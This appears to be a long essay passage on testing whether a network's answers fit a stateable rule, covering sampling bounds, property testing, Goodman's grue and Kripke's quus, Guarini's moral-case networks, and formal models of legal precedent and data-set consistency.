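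Random questions are also a poor test of a rule that few cases satisfy. Suppose a lender's policy approves only applicants who meet ten particular conditions, and the tester fills in each feature by tossing a coin. Only one applicant in 1,024 will qualify. A network that rejects every applicant disagrees with the policy on less than 0.1% of cases, and it would pass the 90-question test 92% of the time.

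Deliberately chosen variants work much better here. The tester can write one application that meets all ten conditions and ten more that each break one of them. The network that refuses everybody fails on the first question, and a network that ignores one of the conditions fails on the variant that breaks it. But she didn't draw these 11 cases at random, so the formula doesn't apply and she can't turn a clean result into a percentage for the whole range. A sensible test includes both random and deliberately chosen questions.

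### Testing whether any rule of a certain form fits

Often the tester has no particular rule in mind and wants to know whether any rule of a certain form fits the network. She collects the network's answers to *m* random cases and searches H, the set of all rules of that form, for one that fits every answer. The number of rules in H is written |H|.

The danger is that a bad rule fits by luck. A single rule that disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of cases fits all *m* answers with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is never more than *e*^(−ε*m*). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits is at most |H| × *e*^(−ε*m*). If the tester will accept a risk of δ, she needs

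*m* ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ln is the natural logarithm. UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 1*, a set of lecture slides, applies this to "and" rules, such as "approve if there is a guarantor and no past default". An "and" rule can require a feature, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3^100 such rules over 100 features, a number with 48 digits. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 2,290 cases are enough. Each extra feature triples the number of rules but adds only about 22 cases, because the formula uses the logarithm of |H|.

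| What the tester wants to check | Random cases that suffice |
|---|---|
| One stated rule | 90 |
| Any "and" rule over 10 features | 312 |
| Any two-level decision tree using two of 100 features | 318 |
| Any "and" rule over 100 features | 2,290 |
| Any two "and" rules joined by "or", over 100 features | 4,487 |
| Any rule of up to 1,000 characters | 92,198 |

The lender's rule belongs to the fifth row because it joins "guarantor" and "steady income and no past default" with "or". The last row uses a version of the bound in lecture notes from the University of Washington. The bound covers every rule that can be written within a given number of bits, in a fixed language where each text determines the answer to every case. This could be a programming language but not English, because "approve reasonable applicants" doesn't specify which applicants to approve.

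If the tester finds a rule in H that fits, the theorem applies however the network produced its answers, because it makes no assumption about where the correct answers come from (Schapire and Cofer 2018, *COS 511*). The rule would predict a network that copies its nearest stored case just as well. A tester who already has a rule, from any source, can skip the large sample and check the rule on 90 fresh random cases, although it can be hard to agree on what a rule recovered from a network implies for each case.

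### When no rule in the class fits

If the network has no noise and no rule in H fits its answers, then it doesn't follow any rule in H exactly. This follows deductively, sometimes from very few answers.

UW-Madison describes a way to search the "and" rules. The search starts with every possible condition and removes each one that some approved applicant fails to meet. Any "and" rule that fits the approvals can use only the conditions that remain. If a refused applicant meets all of these, no "and" rule fits. The lender's network approves one applicant who has a guarantor and a past default but no steady income, and another who has a steady income but no guarantor or past default. These two differ in every feature, so no condition remains, and the only "and" rule left is the one that approves everyone. A single refusal excludes that rule, so three answers are enough to exclude all 27 "and"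 rules over three features. With 100 features, two approved applicants who differ in all 100 and one refused applicant would exclude all 3^100.

However, a single exception excludes a rule, even one that is right about 999 cases in every 1,000, and most people would still want to know about that rule. The tester should therefore also look for the rule in H with the fewest errors. If the best one gets 20% of 922 random cases wrong, she can be 99% confident that every rule in H disagrees with the network on more than 15% of cases, because a rule that was wrong on only 15% would almost certainly have got less than 20% of the sample wrong. The number 922 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, and it doesn't depend on the size of H.

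The size of the class of rules matters again if she wants to trust a rule because it did well. Schapire asked his students to guess yes-or-no labels for the numbers 1 to 30, which had been set by coin flips. The student who did best on the first ten got 20% of them wrong, then got 40% wrong on the next ten. A large class of rules contains many that do well by luck in the same way. To be 99% sure that the best "and" rule over 100 features has a true error rate no more than five percentage points above its measured one, she needs 22,894 cases.

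Even with enough answers, she may be unable to finish the search. Finding three "and" rules that fit a set of answers when joined by "or" is an NP-complete problem, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every such set.

### Testing a class without finding the rule

Property testing, a branch of computer science, avoids the search. It uses a small number of questions to distinguish functions that have some property from functions that are far from every function that has it. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised the best-known example, a test for linear rules.

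Write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A linear rule selects some of the features and answers 1 if an odd number of them are present. Jonathan Dancy's drug that swaps red and blue gives a rule of this sort, since the thing is red if exactly one of "looks red" and "drug taken" is true. To add two cases *x* and *y*, keep the features that exactly one of them has. Every linear rule then satisfies

*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*)

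where 1 + 1 counts as 0. In the drug example, let *x* be "looks red, no drug", for which the answer is red, or 1. Let *y* be "looks red, drug taken", for which the answer is blue, or 0. Both cases look red, so that feature cancels and *x* + *y* is "looks blue, drug taken". The answer there is red, and 1 + 0 = 1.

The tester picks *x* and *y* at random, queries the network on *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, checks whether the equation holds, and repeats. A linear rule passes every time. Conversely, if at least a fraction 1 − ε of all triples pass, then some linear rule agrees with the network on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all cases, as O'Donnell and Tan (2012) prove in a few lines in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*.

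The proof scores each linear rule by the share of cases where it agrees with the network minus the share where it disagrees. The squares of these scores add up to 1, and the share of triples that pass is ½ plus half the sum of their cubes. The sum of the cubes is at most the largest score times the sum of the squares, which equals the largest score. So if at least 1 − ε of the triples pass, the largest score is at least 1 − 2ε, and the rule with that score disagrees with the network on at most ε of the cases.

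So a network that differs from every linear rule on more than 5% of cases fails each random triple with a probability above 5%, and 90 triples will expose it with 99% confidence. The lender's rule fails much more often, on 18 of the 64 ways to choose *x* and *y* from the eight cases. For example, the lender approves an applicant with only a guarantor and one with only a steady income. A linear rule that did the same would have to refuse an applicant with both, but the lender approves that applicant too. The lender's rule is short and easy to state but isn't linear, so failing this test doesn't mean that a network lacks a stateable rule.

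Ninety triples take 270 questions, however many features there are. Searching all the linear rules would take 1,479 random cases for 100 features, by the earlier formula, and nearly 14,000 for 1,000 features. With 100 features, the tester can instead ask about each feature on its own, work out the only linear rule that could fit, and check it on 90 random cases, which takes 190 questions in total. Above 180 features, the triples need fewer questions than this method. They are also less sensitive to exceptions, since one odd answer about a single feature would give the tester the wrong rule.

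According to *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024), the number of questions needed to test linearity, or most other reasonable properties, grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. A tester who asks far fewer than 1/ε questions will probably miss all the exceptional cases.

The test can also accept networks that nearly follow a linear rule, if the tester counts failures instead of stopping at the first. A network that departs from a linear rule on at most a fraction ε of questions fails at most about 3ε of the triples, because each of the three questions has at most a chance ε of being an exception. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states this result in general form. Random errors also cause failures. A model that follows a linear rule but answers wrongly at random 2% of the time fails 5.8% of triples, and it would pass 90 triples in a row only about once in 200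 attempts.

A network that passes is close to some linear rule, but the tester doesn't know which. O'Donnell and Tan describe how she can still find out what the rule requires for a particular case *x*. She picks a random *y*, asks the network about *y* and *x* + *y*, and adds the two answers. If the network disagrees with the rule on at most 5% of cases, the sum matches the rule at least 90% of the time, and repeating this with new choices of *y* makes the result more certain. If the network's own answer about *x* differs from this result, she has found an exception to the rule without knowing the rule itself.

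### Rules that use only a few features

It is more plausible that a lender's network uses only a few of the features it receives than that it uses a linear rule. Computer scientists call a function that depends on at most *k* features a *k*-junta, and they have found tests for juntas and for many kinds of short rule.

Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced a general method for building such tests in 2007. Suppose an application has 100 features and the network uses three of them. The tester assigns the features at random to 30 blocks, and the three that matter land in separate blocks about 90% of the time. She then takes two applicants who got different answers and creates a mixed applicant by replacing the first applicant's values with the second's in half of the blocks where they differ. The mixed applicant's answer must differ from that of one of the original two, so she keeps that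 pair and halves the remaining blocks again. After at most five steps, she has a single block that changes the answer.

She repeats this to look for more blocks that matter. If she finds more than *k*, the network depends on more than *k* features. If not, she can treat each block as one feature and check whether any rule of the chosen form fits this much smaller problem. The number of blocks she needs depends on *k* and on how exact the test has to be, and is the same whether the application had 100 features or 100,000.

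Bshouty (2019) refined the method in *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* by choosing the questions more carefully. The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the number of questions grows but not exactly how many are needed. They assume that each random case is equally likely.

| Form of rule | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| One "and" rule with at most *k* conditions | 1/ε |
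| *s* "and" rules joined by "or" | *s*/ε |
| Decision tree with *s* endpoints | *s*/ε |
| Any rule that depends on at most *k* features | *k*/ε |

In all of these bounds, the number of questions grows with the size of the rule and not with the total number of features, so a short rule takes few questions to test even if the application form is very long.

Bshouty and Haddad (2026), in *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold*, improved the bound for juntas from *k* log *k* + *k*/ε queries to *k*2^*k* + 1/ε when ε is small enough. For *k* = 10 and ε = 0.05, the older bound is much better, at a little over 200 queries against 10,260, ignoring constant factors. For ε = 0.00001, the older bound is about a million and the new one about 110,000. The new bound therefore helps a tester who wants to rule out very rare exceptions, but not one who is content with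 95% agreement.

Passing one of these tests doesn't always mean that the rule is short. A rule that depends on 20 features may still need a table of more than a million lines. *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2021) gives a test that accepts decision trees of depth *d* and rejects functions that are far from every tree of depth *d*². A tree of depth 5 reaches an answer in at most five yes-or-no questions and has at most 32 endpoints, so it fits on a page. But a network that passes the test for depth 5 might be close only to a tree of depth 25, which can have 33,554,432 endpoints. Many of the tests for short rules also need computing time that grows exponentially with the size of the rule.

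### Where the formulas stop applying

All of these percentages depend on how the tester draws her cases. If she tosses a coin for each of 30 features, many of her applicants will have impossible combinations, such as being both retired and a schoolchild. Agreement on 95% of such applicants is weak evidence about a bank's real customers. If she draws real applications instead, the formulas for one stated rule and for a class H still hold, with ε now measuring disagreement among real applicants. The linearity test is harder to adapt, because adding two real applicants usually produces an unrealistic one. Bshouty also gives tests for cases drawn from an unknown distribution, but they need more questions. For a decision tree with *s* endpoints, the bound rises from *s*/ε to *s*²/ε, and the tester still has to ask about some invented applicants.

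The formulas also assume that the questions are drawn independently. Suppose a tester writes nine application letters and makes ten versions of each by changing the name and the amount. If the network's mistakes depend only on the rest of the wording, she has in effect asked nine questions, and with nine questions she would miss a 5% disagreement rate 63% of the time.

Letters raise another problem because they have no agreed list of features. Adding "I missed two payments in 2019" adds a past default, but it also makes the letter longer and perhaps makes its writer seem more honest. If the answer changes, any of these could be the reason. There is also no obvious way to add two letters, so the linearity test can't start until someone has chosen a vocabulary and written a letter for each combination of features. The results then apply to letters written in that way.

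Someone who has the network's weights can test it without asking any questions. In *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, Czumaj and Sohler (2025) read a random sample of the weights of a simple network with one inner layer. To decide whether the network always answers 0, they need to read only a fixed number of weights, however large the network is. They count a network as close to a rule if changing a small share of its weights would make it follow the rule on nearly all inputs. This standard is so loose that, by their account, every network of this type is close either to one that always answers 0 or to one that answers 1 whenever any feature is present. The lender who wants to know why his network refused someone needs a much stricter standard.

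### Grue and quus

Even with perfect sampling and no noise, a finite number of answers never singles out one rule. Two philosophical examples explain why.

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Under his definition, which Chow quotes in *Goodman's original definition of grue*, a thing examined before some time *t* is grue if it is green, and any other thing is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so if *t* is still to come, every one of them is also grue. The same observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which make opposite predictions about emeralds first examined after *t*. As Chow stresses, no emerald has to change colour for "all emeralds are grue" to be true. The blue emeralds would be the ones that nobody had examined before *t*.

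The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes Saul Kripke's example of someone who has never added a number larger than 56. She believes that "plus" has always meant addition for her. A sceptic suggests that it meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both meanings. If she is asked for 68 + 57, she should say 125 if she meant plus and 5 if she meant quus.

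Kripke's sceptic allows us to know everything about her past behaviour and her mind, and argues that none of it makes it true that she meant plus. His question isn't mainly how we could find out which she meant. A counterfactual consistency test has the more modest purpose of finding out which rules match a network's answers over a fixed range of cases, and it can easily tell quus from plus. If the tester picks both numbers at random from 0 to 999, plus and quus disagree on 99.7% of the questions, so one question will almost certainly separate them. But a version of quus that differs from plus only above a million would give the same answers as plus throughout that range.

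Real systems change their behaviour beyond a certain size. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* discusses an experiment by Yuntian Deng in which OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, multiplied two four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% of products right when one number had six digits and the other eight. A tester who stopped at four digits would have missed this. The essay argues that schools and chip makers also have to use finite tests to check a rule with no upper limit, and that they settle for a practical guarantee.

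Goodman's observer has to wait until *t* to examine later emeralds, but someone testing a network that reads the date on an application can type in a date ten years from now. She can still never refute a grue-like rule that follows the lending policy on exactly the cases in her test and does the opposite on all others. But if the network's weights were already fixed when she drew her cases, those cases could miss all its exceptions only by chance, with probability (1 − ε)^*m*.

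Each new answer halves the number of possible patterns that fit the answers so far. With 30 features, the answers to 90 different questions reduce that number from 2 to the power 1,073,741,824 to 2 to the power 1,073,741,734.

Far fewer answers can rule out every short rule, because fewer than 2 to the power 6,644 rules fit into a thousand characters. If a network's answers were as patternless as coin flips, each short rule would have one chance in 2 to the power 6,651 of matching 6,651 answers, and the chance that any of them matched would be below 1 in 128. A few thousand answers can therefore show that no short rule fits, but showing that only one rule fits would take the full billion.

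Goodman's example also shows that whether a rule counts as short depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", and would find "green" more complicated than "grue". So a tester who finds that no short rule fits a network has excluded only the rules that are short in her own vocabulary.

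## What decided cases commit a reasoner to: moral and legal examples

The tester in the loan example can test the network on as many new applicants as she likes, but a court, or a person thinking about a moral dilemma, usually has to work out whether a limited number of past verdicts settle a new case. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small networks on moral verdicts to see whether they could do this without principles. Legal theorists have worked out exactly when a new verdict contradicts the old ones.

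### Guarini's networks

In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, Guarini (2006) used his own neural network to explore Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that such networks could support particularism. He concluded that a network might be able to classify a nontrivial range of cases without principles, but that reclassification (changing one's verdict on an old case) was more of a problem.

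Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes a later network, the Moral Case Classifier. In each of its cases, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and most cases add motives or consequences. The network should label "Jill kills Jack to make money" impermissible, but it should label a killing permissible if Jill acts to defend herself and the innocent, and many innocent people survive as a result.

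The network receives a case one phrase at a time through eight input units, which feed 24 inner units, which feed a single output unit. Another 24 units store a copy of the inner units' activity while the next phrase comes in, so information about who did what is still available when the consequences arrive. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Training went much better when the network had to give a verdict as the phrases came in than when it gave one only at the end.

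Guarini gives no overall accuracy figure, but he reports results for two groups of test cases modelled on a 1971 argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson. She imagines that you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys. She argues that you may disconnect yourself, and that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Some people reply that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, while abortion kills. Guarini labelled his cases in line with this reply. He trained the network on four cases in which someone allows a death and becomes free of an imposed burden (permissible), and four in which someone kills with the same result (impermissible). The network then gave the same verdicts in all 33 test cases of each kind.

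Philosophers use the term "contrast cases" for counterfactual variants that differ in a single feature. Guarini also tested the features separately. The network classified "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence given, as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a blank, which was new to the network, it classified "Jill ___ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results" as permissible. Killing seems to count against an act and freedom from a burden in its favour, and killing seems to outweigh freedom when both are present. Someone could still object that the combination counts as an indivisible whole, whatever its parts do in other cases.

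To answer this objection, Guarini examined the network's inner units. After the network reads a case, their activity is a list of 24 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 24-dimensional space. He used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these points varied most. Along the first direction, the permissible cases were on one side of zero and the impermissible ones on the other. Cases with more features such as killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocents were generally further to the impermissible side, while self-defence or the relief of extreme suffering had the opposite effect. This pattern would be hard to explain if the parts of a case made no contribution of their own.

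In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, but surprisingly, its inner activity was closer to that for the permissible cases than to that for the impermissible ones. Guarini's explanation is that freedom from the burden counts for more than killing in the weights that lead to the inner units, but for less in the weights that lead to the output. He thinks something similar may happen in people who condemn abortion after rape but are surprised by the force of the violinist argument.

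This result depends on how we measure closeness. Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a cluster spreads in each direction, so a distant point can count as close to a widely spread cluster. He accepts that another measure might give a different result.

We can't learn much about people from a network this small, and Guarini himself says that its 57 units are not biologically plausible. He also supplied the labels and the vocabulary. If killing always counts against an act in his labels, a network that learns them will probably count it that way too. A network has no way to tell from the descriptions "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" that both acts violate someone's autonomy. A person who learns the concept of autonomy may suddenly see the similarity, but the network would need more training, which is one reason why it has difficulty with reclassification.

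The experiments show that a system can learn to apply moral distinctions to new cases from a few dozen verdicts, without anyone giving it a principle, but they leave open whether some principle fits its answers. Guarini doesn't report checking whether a simple weighted sum of the phrases would give the same verdicts, and his analysis suggests that it might come close.

### Surveyable standards

Guarini distinguishes total moral standards from contributory ones. A total standard settles the verdict by itself. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard and Jill killed Jack, she acted wrongly, whatever the circumstances. If it is a contributory standard, killing counts against an act, but other considerations may outweigh it.

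In the weak form that Guarini uses, a feature's contribution can vary in strength but not in direction. Planning may make a killing worse if the killer is a bank robber. In a war of self-defence, careful planning may make killing less bad because it keeps the killing from getting out of hand, but the killing still counts against the act, as it does in the robber's case.

*Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* calls a standard surveyable if people can use it as a premise when they reason about what to do, which is close to what "stateable" means here. Its example of an unsurveyable standard is a principle 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes long, and it adds that a single volume is probably too long as well. A computer could still use such a principle. The paper estimates that the code of the operating system Debian 4.0 would fill about 1,000 volumes.

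A weak contributory standard can be surveyable even if we could never list everything that makes killing count for more or less, because it requires only a manageable list of the conditions under which killing counts at all.

Guarini has two main arguments that particularists underrate such standards. One is that if no feature had even a usual direction, we would have to store the verdict on every combination separately, like "massive lookup tables", and could not generalise to new cases. This doesn't follow, because under a linear rule, which answers yes if an odd number of certain features are present, each of those features counts for a yes exactly as often as against it, yet the rule is short and a system can learn it from examples. In any case, Dancy accepts that features have default directions, which the context may reverse.

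The argument from similarity is better. A large man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, and everyone inside will die unless he moves. Compare three versions of the story:

1. The people inside can get out only by killing him.
2. They can get out by wounding him gravely.
3. They only need to ask him to make an effort.

Suppose that killing a man, wounding him and asking him to move would each be permissible if needed to save everyone. Killing him still seems much more like wounding him than like asking him to move. If the need to save everyone had cancelled the moral importance of killing, nothing would make killing him more like wounding him than like asking him to move. The natural explanation is that killing still counts against the act but is outweighed.

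Dancy can accept this about the cave, since he allows that default reasons sometimes keep their direction. But it means that whenever he uses an example like this, he should show that the reason has changed direction and hasn't just been outweighed.

Unlike rules, contributory standards can also leave the verdict open. "Killing counts against an act and saving lives counts in its favour" is compatible with either verdict about the man in the cave. A network could therefore have a short list of such standards without having any stateable rule that predicts its answers.

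### Does an argument by analogy need a rule?

Lawyers have a similar dispute about past cases. In 1996, Scott Brewer argued that an analogy between two cases depends on a rule from which the verdict follows deductively. He called theorists who deny this "mystics".

The best argument for Brewer's view is that any two cases have infinitely many similarities and infinitely many differences. For example, two defendants are alike in not being identical to one fish, to two fish, to three fish, and so on. Similarity can't support a verdict until something determines which similarities matter, and a rule would do this. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* accepts that we need some general limits on relevance, but denies that they must amount to a total standard. Guarini's network learned to treat some cases as closer than others while it was learning to classify them, and nobody told it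 which cases were similar or gave it an exceptionless rule. Brewer could reply that the network's weights determine a rule, but they do so only in the sense that any network's weights do.

The best argument against Brewer comes from how courts depart from earlier decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, common-law courts, such as those in England and the United States, may "distinguish" a precedent. Suppose a trustee wrongfully gives away property he holds for someone else. A court orders the recipient to return it because she received trust property, in breach of trust, without paying for it. A later recipient meets all three conditions, but has already relied on the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it, even though the first ruling seems to require her to return it.

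The later court can change the ruling only by adding to the three original conditions, and the new ruling must still support the result of the first case. Defenders of rules can therefore say that courts have a limited power to amend the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that lawyers don't normally think of distinguishing a case as changing the law the way overruling it does.

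Which description is right matters little for predicting the next verdict. After every decision we can write a rule that fits all the decisions so far, but that rule may fail in the next case if the court can add a condition whenever it notices an important difference.

It may also be unclear which terms the rule should use. In a famous case, a manufacturer was liable to someone who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The ruling might cover drinks, everything people consume, or every article for human use. The result fits all three, and a court's reasoning often, but not always, supports one reading over the others.

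### The formal theory of precedent

Precedents limit what a court can decide, even when it distinguishes them. In 2011, the philosopher John Horty proposed two precise accounts of which decisions they rule out.

His result model assumes that we know which side each feature favours. Once a side has won a case, it must also win any new case that is at least as good for it in every respect. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 30-year-old with five previous offences who has been classified as likely to reoffend. If youth and previous offences both increase the risk, then a 24-year-old with ten previous offences must get the same classification.

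We can apply this to the three decisions the single-node lending network learned from. Staff approved an applicant with a guarantor and a past default, refused one with a steady income and a past default, and approved one with only a steady income. Suppose a guarantor or a steady income never counts against an applicant, and a past default never counts in favour.

| Applicant | What the three decisions require |
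|---|---|
| Guarantor, with any income and any record | approve |
| No guarantor, past default, with any income | refuse |
| No guarantor, no default, steady income | approve |
| None of the three features | nothing |

Three decisions settle seven of the eight possible cases. The lending rule and the method of copying the decision on the nearest past applicant differ only in the remaining case, so both follow the precedents perfectly.

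Suppose another lender approves an applicant with a steady income and a past default, then refuses a second applicant with a steady income, a past default and a guarantor. The second applicant is at least as strong in every respect. If a rule never counts a guarantor against an applicant, it cannot produce both decisions, however complicated it is.

If we don't know whether a guarantor counts for or against an applicant, these two decisions are not enough to show an inconsistency, because a lender who always treats a guarantor as a bad sign could have made both. But suppose the same lender also refuses an applicant with none of the three features and approves one who has only a guarantor. The guarantor now helps in one pair of cases and hurts in the other, so no rule in which each feature always counts the same way fits all four decisions.

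Horty's reason model also takes account of why a side won. As *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) describes it, each decision names one or more features that favour the winner as its reason. The decision implies that this reason, and any larger set of features that includes it, outranks all the features in the case that favoured the loser. A new decision is allowed only if it doesn't reverse any of these priorities.

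In the loan example, the lender's first approval ranks steady income above a past default, so the lender must also rank steady income plus a guarantor above a past default. To refuse the second applicant, the lender would have to cite the default as the reason, which would reverse that ranking and contradict the first decision.

The two models can disagree about a new case. Suppose the lender approves someone with a guarantor, a steady income and a past default, and gives the steady income as its reason. The next applicant has a steady income and a past default but no guarantor. Under the result model, the lender may refuse her, because her case is weaker than the first. Under the reason model, it has to approve her, because it has already ranked steady income above a default. If she also had unpaid taxes, the lender could refuse her under the reason model, since it has never ranked steady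 income above a default and unpaid taxes together. In that model, such a refusal counts as distinguishing the precedent.

A network that gives only answers provides no reasons to rank, so we can check it only against the result model. A violation excludes every rule with the given directions, short or long, but passing the check doesn't show that a short rule exists. Suppose applicants have 30 yes-or-no features, each worded so that "yes" favours approval. We could approve everyone with 16 or more yeses, refuse everyone with 14 or fewer, and toss a coin for each of the 155,117,520 possible applicants with exactly 15. These decisions would never violate a precedent, because no applicant with 15 yeses is at least as strong as another on every feature. But nearly all the resulting patterns would be far too irregular to write down in a thousand characters.

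A particularist will reply that a violation may be reasonable, because a factor that counts for an outcome in one case can count against it in another. A lender might think that someone with a past default looks for a guarantor only when she expects to default again, so that having a guarantor counts against her. Van Woerkom and colleagues quote a similar example from Prakken and Sartor, in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go. They accept that the result model can impose the wrong verdict in such cases.

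We could answer the particularist by adding a feature that counts against the applicant, "has both a past default and a guarantor". The lender's two decisions then no longer conflict, because the second applicant is worse in one respect. But if we may add a new feature after every conflict, no set of decisions will violate the model. The test is only informative if the tester chooses the features, and which way each one counts, before seeing the answers.

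### How well data sets obey precedent

Machine-learning data sets consist of cases with labels, so we can treat them as collections of decided cases. Van Woerkom and colleagues did this with several data sets and measured their consistency. A case is inconsistent if another case in the data forces the opposite label. The consistency percentage is the share of cases that are not inconsistent:

100 × (1 − number of inconsistent cases / number of all cases)

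They also counted landmarks, which are cases whose label doesn't follow from any other case in the data. To decide which label each feature supports, they used logistic regression, which gives each feature a positive or negative weight.

| Data set | Cases | Consistency | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical mushrooms | 8,124 | 100% | 23 |
| Dutch tort law, labelled by a formula | 1,024 | 98.6% | 18 |
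| Customers of a fictional telephone company | 7,010 | 95.6% | 6,009 |
| University admissions | 500 | 91.2% | 90 |
| Invented welfare benefit, labelled by a formula | 99,988 | 48.5% | 462 |
| COMPAS | 5,873 | 8.1% | 88 |
| COMPAS, age and previous offences only | 1,342 | 4.2% | 12 |
| The same two features, relabelled by a rule | 907 | 100% | 6 |

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The labels in this data set record whether each person reoffended within two years, not the program's estimates. If an older person with a shorter record reoffends, that sets no precedent for a younger person with a longer one, so there is little reason to expect the labels to be consistent.

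Van Woerkom and colleagues then replaced the labels with the outputs of a short rule. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. The data became fully consistent, and six landmarks were enough to decide all the other cases. When consistent data have so few landmarks, the landmarks amount to a short rule.

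In the welfare data, the same feature can count for or against a claim, depending on the case. The benefit helps pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. The hospital must be less than a certain distance away if the patient is staying there, and at least that far away if not, so a greater distance helps some claims and hurts others. Logistic regression gave distance a tiny negative weight, while another statistical method gave it a tiny positive one, and this chance difference in sign changed the consistency from 48.5% to 71.1%.

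Consistency rose to 100% after van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance, type of patient and sex (which affected the pension age) from both the data and the formula. Replacing these features with "meets the distance requirement" and "has reached pension age" would have had the same effect, because both always favour the claim. The formula was already short before these changes, so a low percentage can simply mean that the tester chose the wrong features to describe the cases.

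A few odd cases can also greatly affect the percentage. In the COMPAS data, a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences did not reoffend, and a 49-year-old woman with none did. Of the 5,400 inconsistent cases, 4,061 conflict with at least one of these two. A test of how closely a network follows precedent should therefore also count the fewest answers that would have to change to remove every conflict. If all the conflicts are between one odd answer and a thousand others, changing that one answer is enough.

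High consistency percentages can be misleading too. In the telephone data, 86% of the cases are landmarks, meaning no other case settles their labels. Cases with so little bearing on each other can seldom conflict, so 95.6% consistency is not very impressive. The mushroom data, with 23 landmarks among 8,124 cases, are much better evidence of a simple pattern.

In Guarini's terms, the percentage tests for contributory standards whose strength may vary. This is less demanding than testing how well a weighted sum of the features could separate the two labels, which is partly how Van Woerkom and colleagues interpret it. For example, the rule "approve if there is a guarantor and a steady income, or if there is a house and a savings account" gives fully consistent answers, because every feature keeps its direction. But no fixed weights can produce those answers, for much the same reason as in Dancy's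 drug example. Guarantor with income and house with savings must each reach the pass mark, while guarantor with house and income with savings must each fall short. Both sets of pairs contain the same four features, so their total weights are equal.

None of these data sets records the verdicts of real judges or the answers of a trained network, so the percentages don't measure how consistent judges or networks are. To test a network, we would replace the labels with its own answers. Van Woerkom and colleagues suggest that it might then be better to get the directions from the network too, since we want to know how it treats the features, whatever we think of them.

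### When the precedents already conflict

Horty's original reason model assumes that past decisions are consistent. Real collections of decisions often aren't, and a language model's bail decisions may also contradict each other. Ilaria Canavotto has therefore generalised the model. In her version, a court may make any decision that doesn't create a new conflict, even if it can't resolve the old ones.

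Fungwacharakorn and colleagues illustrate conflicting precedents with disputes about whether someone who has worked abroad may move their tax residence there. In the first precedent, the person had spent only a month abroad but had a permanent job there. The home country won because the stay was short. In the second, the person had also opened a foreign bank account, and won because of the job. The precedents conflict because the first ranks a short stay above a job and the second does the reverse.

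A third person has spent a month abroad, has a permanent job there and still owns a house at home. If the court decides for the home country, it ranks a short stay and a house together above a job. The first precedent already implies this ranking, and neither precedent implies the opposite. Deciding for the taxpayer would require the opposite ranking and create a new conflict, so the court must decide for the home country.

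If the third person had no house, the court could decide either way, because the precedents already conflict about a short stay and a job. In every case, at least one verdict adds no new conflict, so a court always has a permitted decision.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues also propose a way to explain the required verdict. Each argument uses some of the facts and a set of precedents that give a clear answer about them. An argument can defeat one that reaches the opposite verdict from fewer facts. In the tax example, an argument that adds her short stay defeats the argument "she has a permanent job abroad, so she wins". An argument that adds her house then defeats the opposing argument from the second precedent. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues prove that a verdict is obligatory exactly when at least one argument survives and every surviving argument supports that verdict.

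We could use this method to find out which further answers would add to a network's contradictions, but not which of its earlier answers were mistakes or whether it had ranked any reasons at all.

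## Experiments that change the training cases

Someone who trains a network can choose its training cases, whereas a court has to work with the precedents it has. She knows which cases the network learned from, and she can remove or alter some of them, retrain the network and see which answers change. If the network learned a rule, its answers should stay the same as long as the remaining cases still support that rule. If it relies on similar cases, it should make mistakes on cases like the ones she removed.

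### Two ways to match a new case

In *Similarity and rules* (1998), Hahn and Chater ask what distinguishes similarity from rules, since each seems able to imitate the other. Copying the answer from the most similar case can be written as a rule, and any rule gives a measure of similarity if we count two cases as identical when the rule gives them the same answer and as completely different when it doesn't. A more realistic example is the rule "call it a builder if it has at least two of long legs, an angular body and spots", which is also a comparison with a typical builder that has all three features. A single node with a weight of 1 for each feature and a threshold of 2 gives the same answers.

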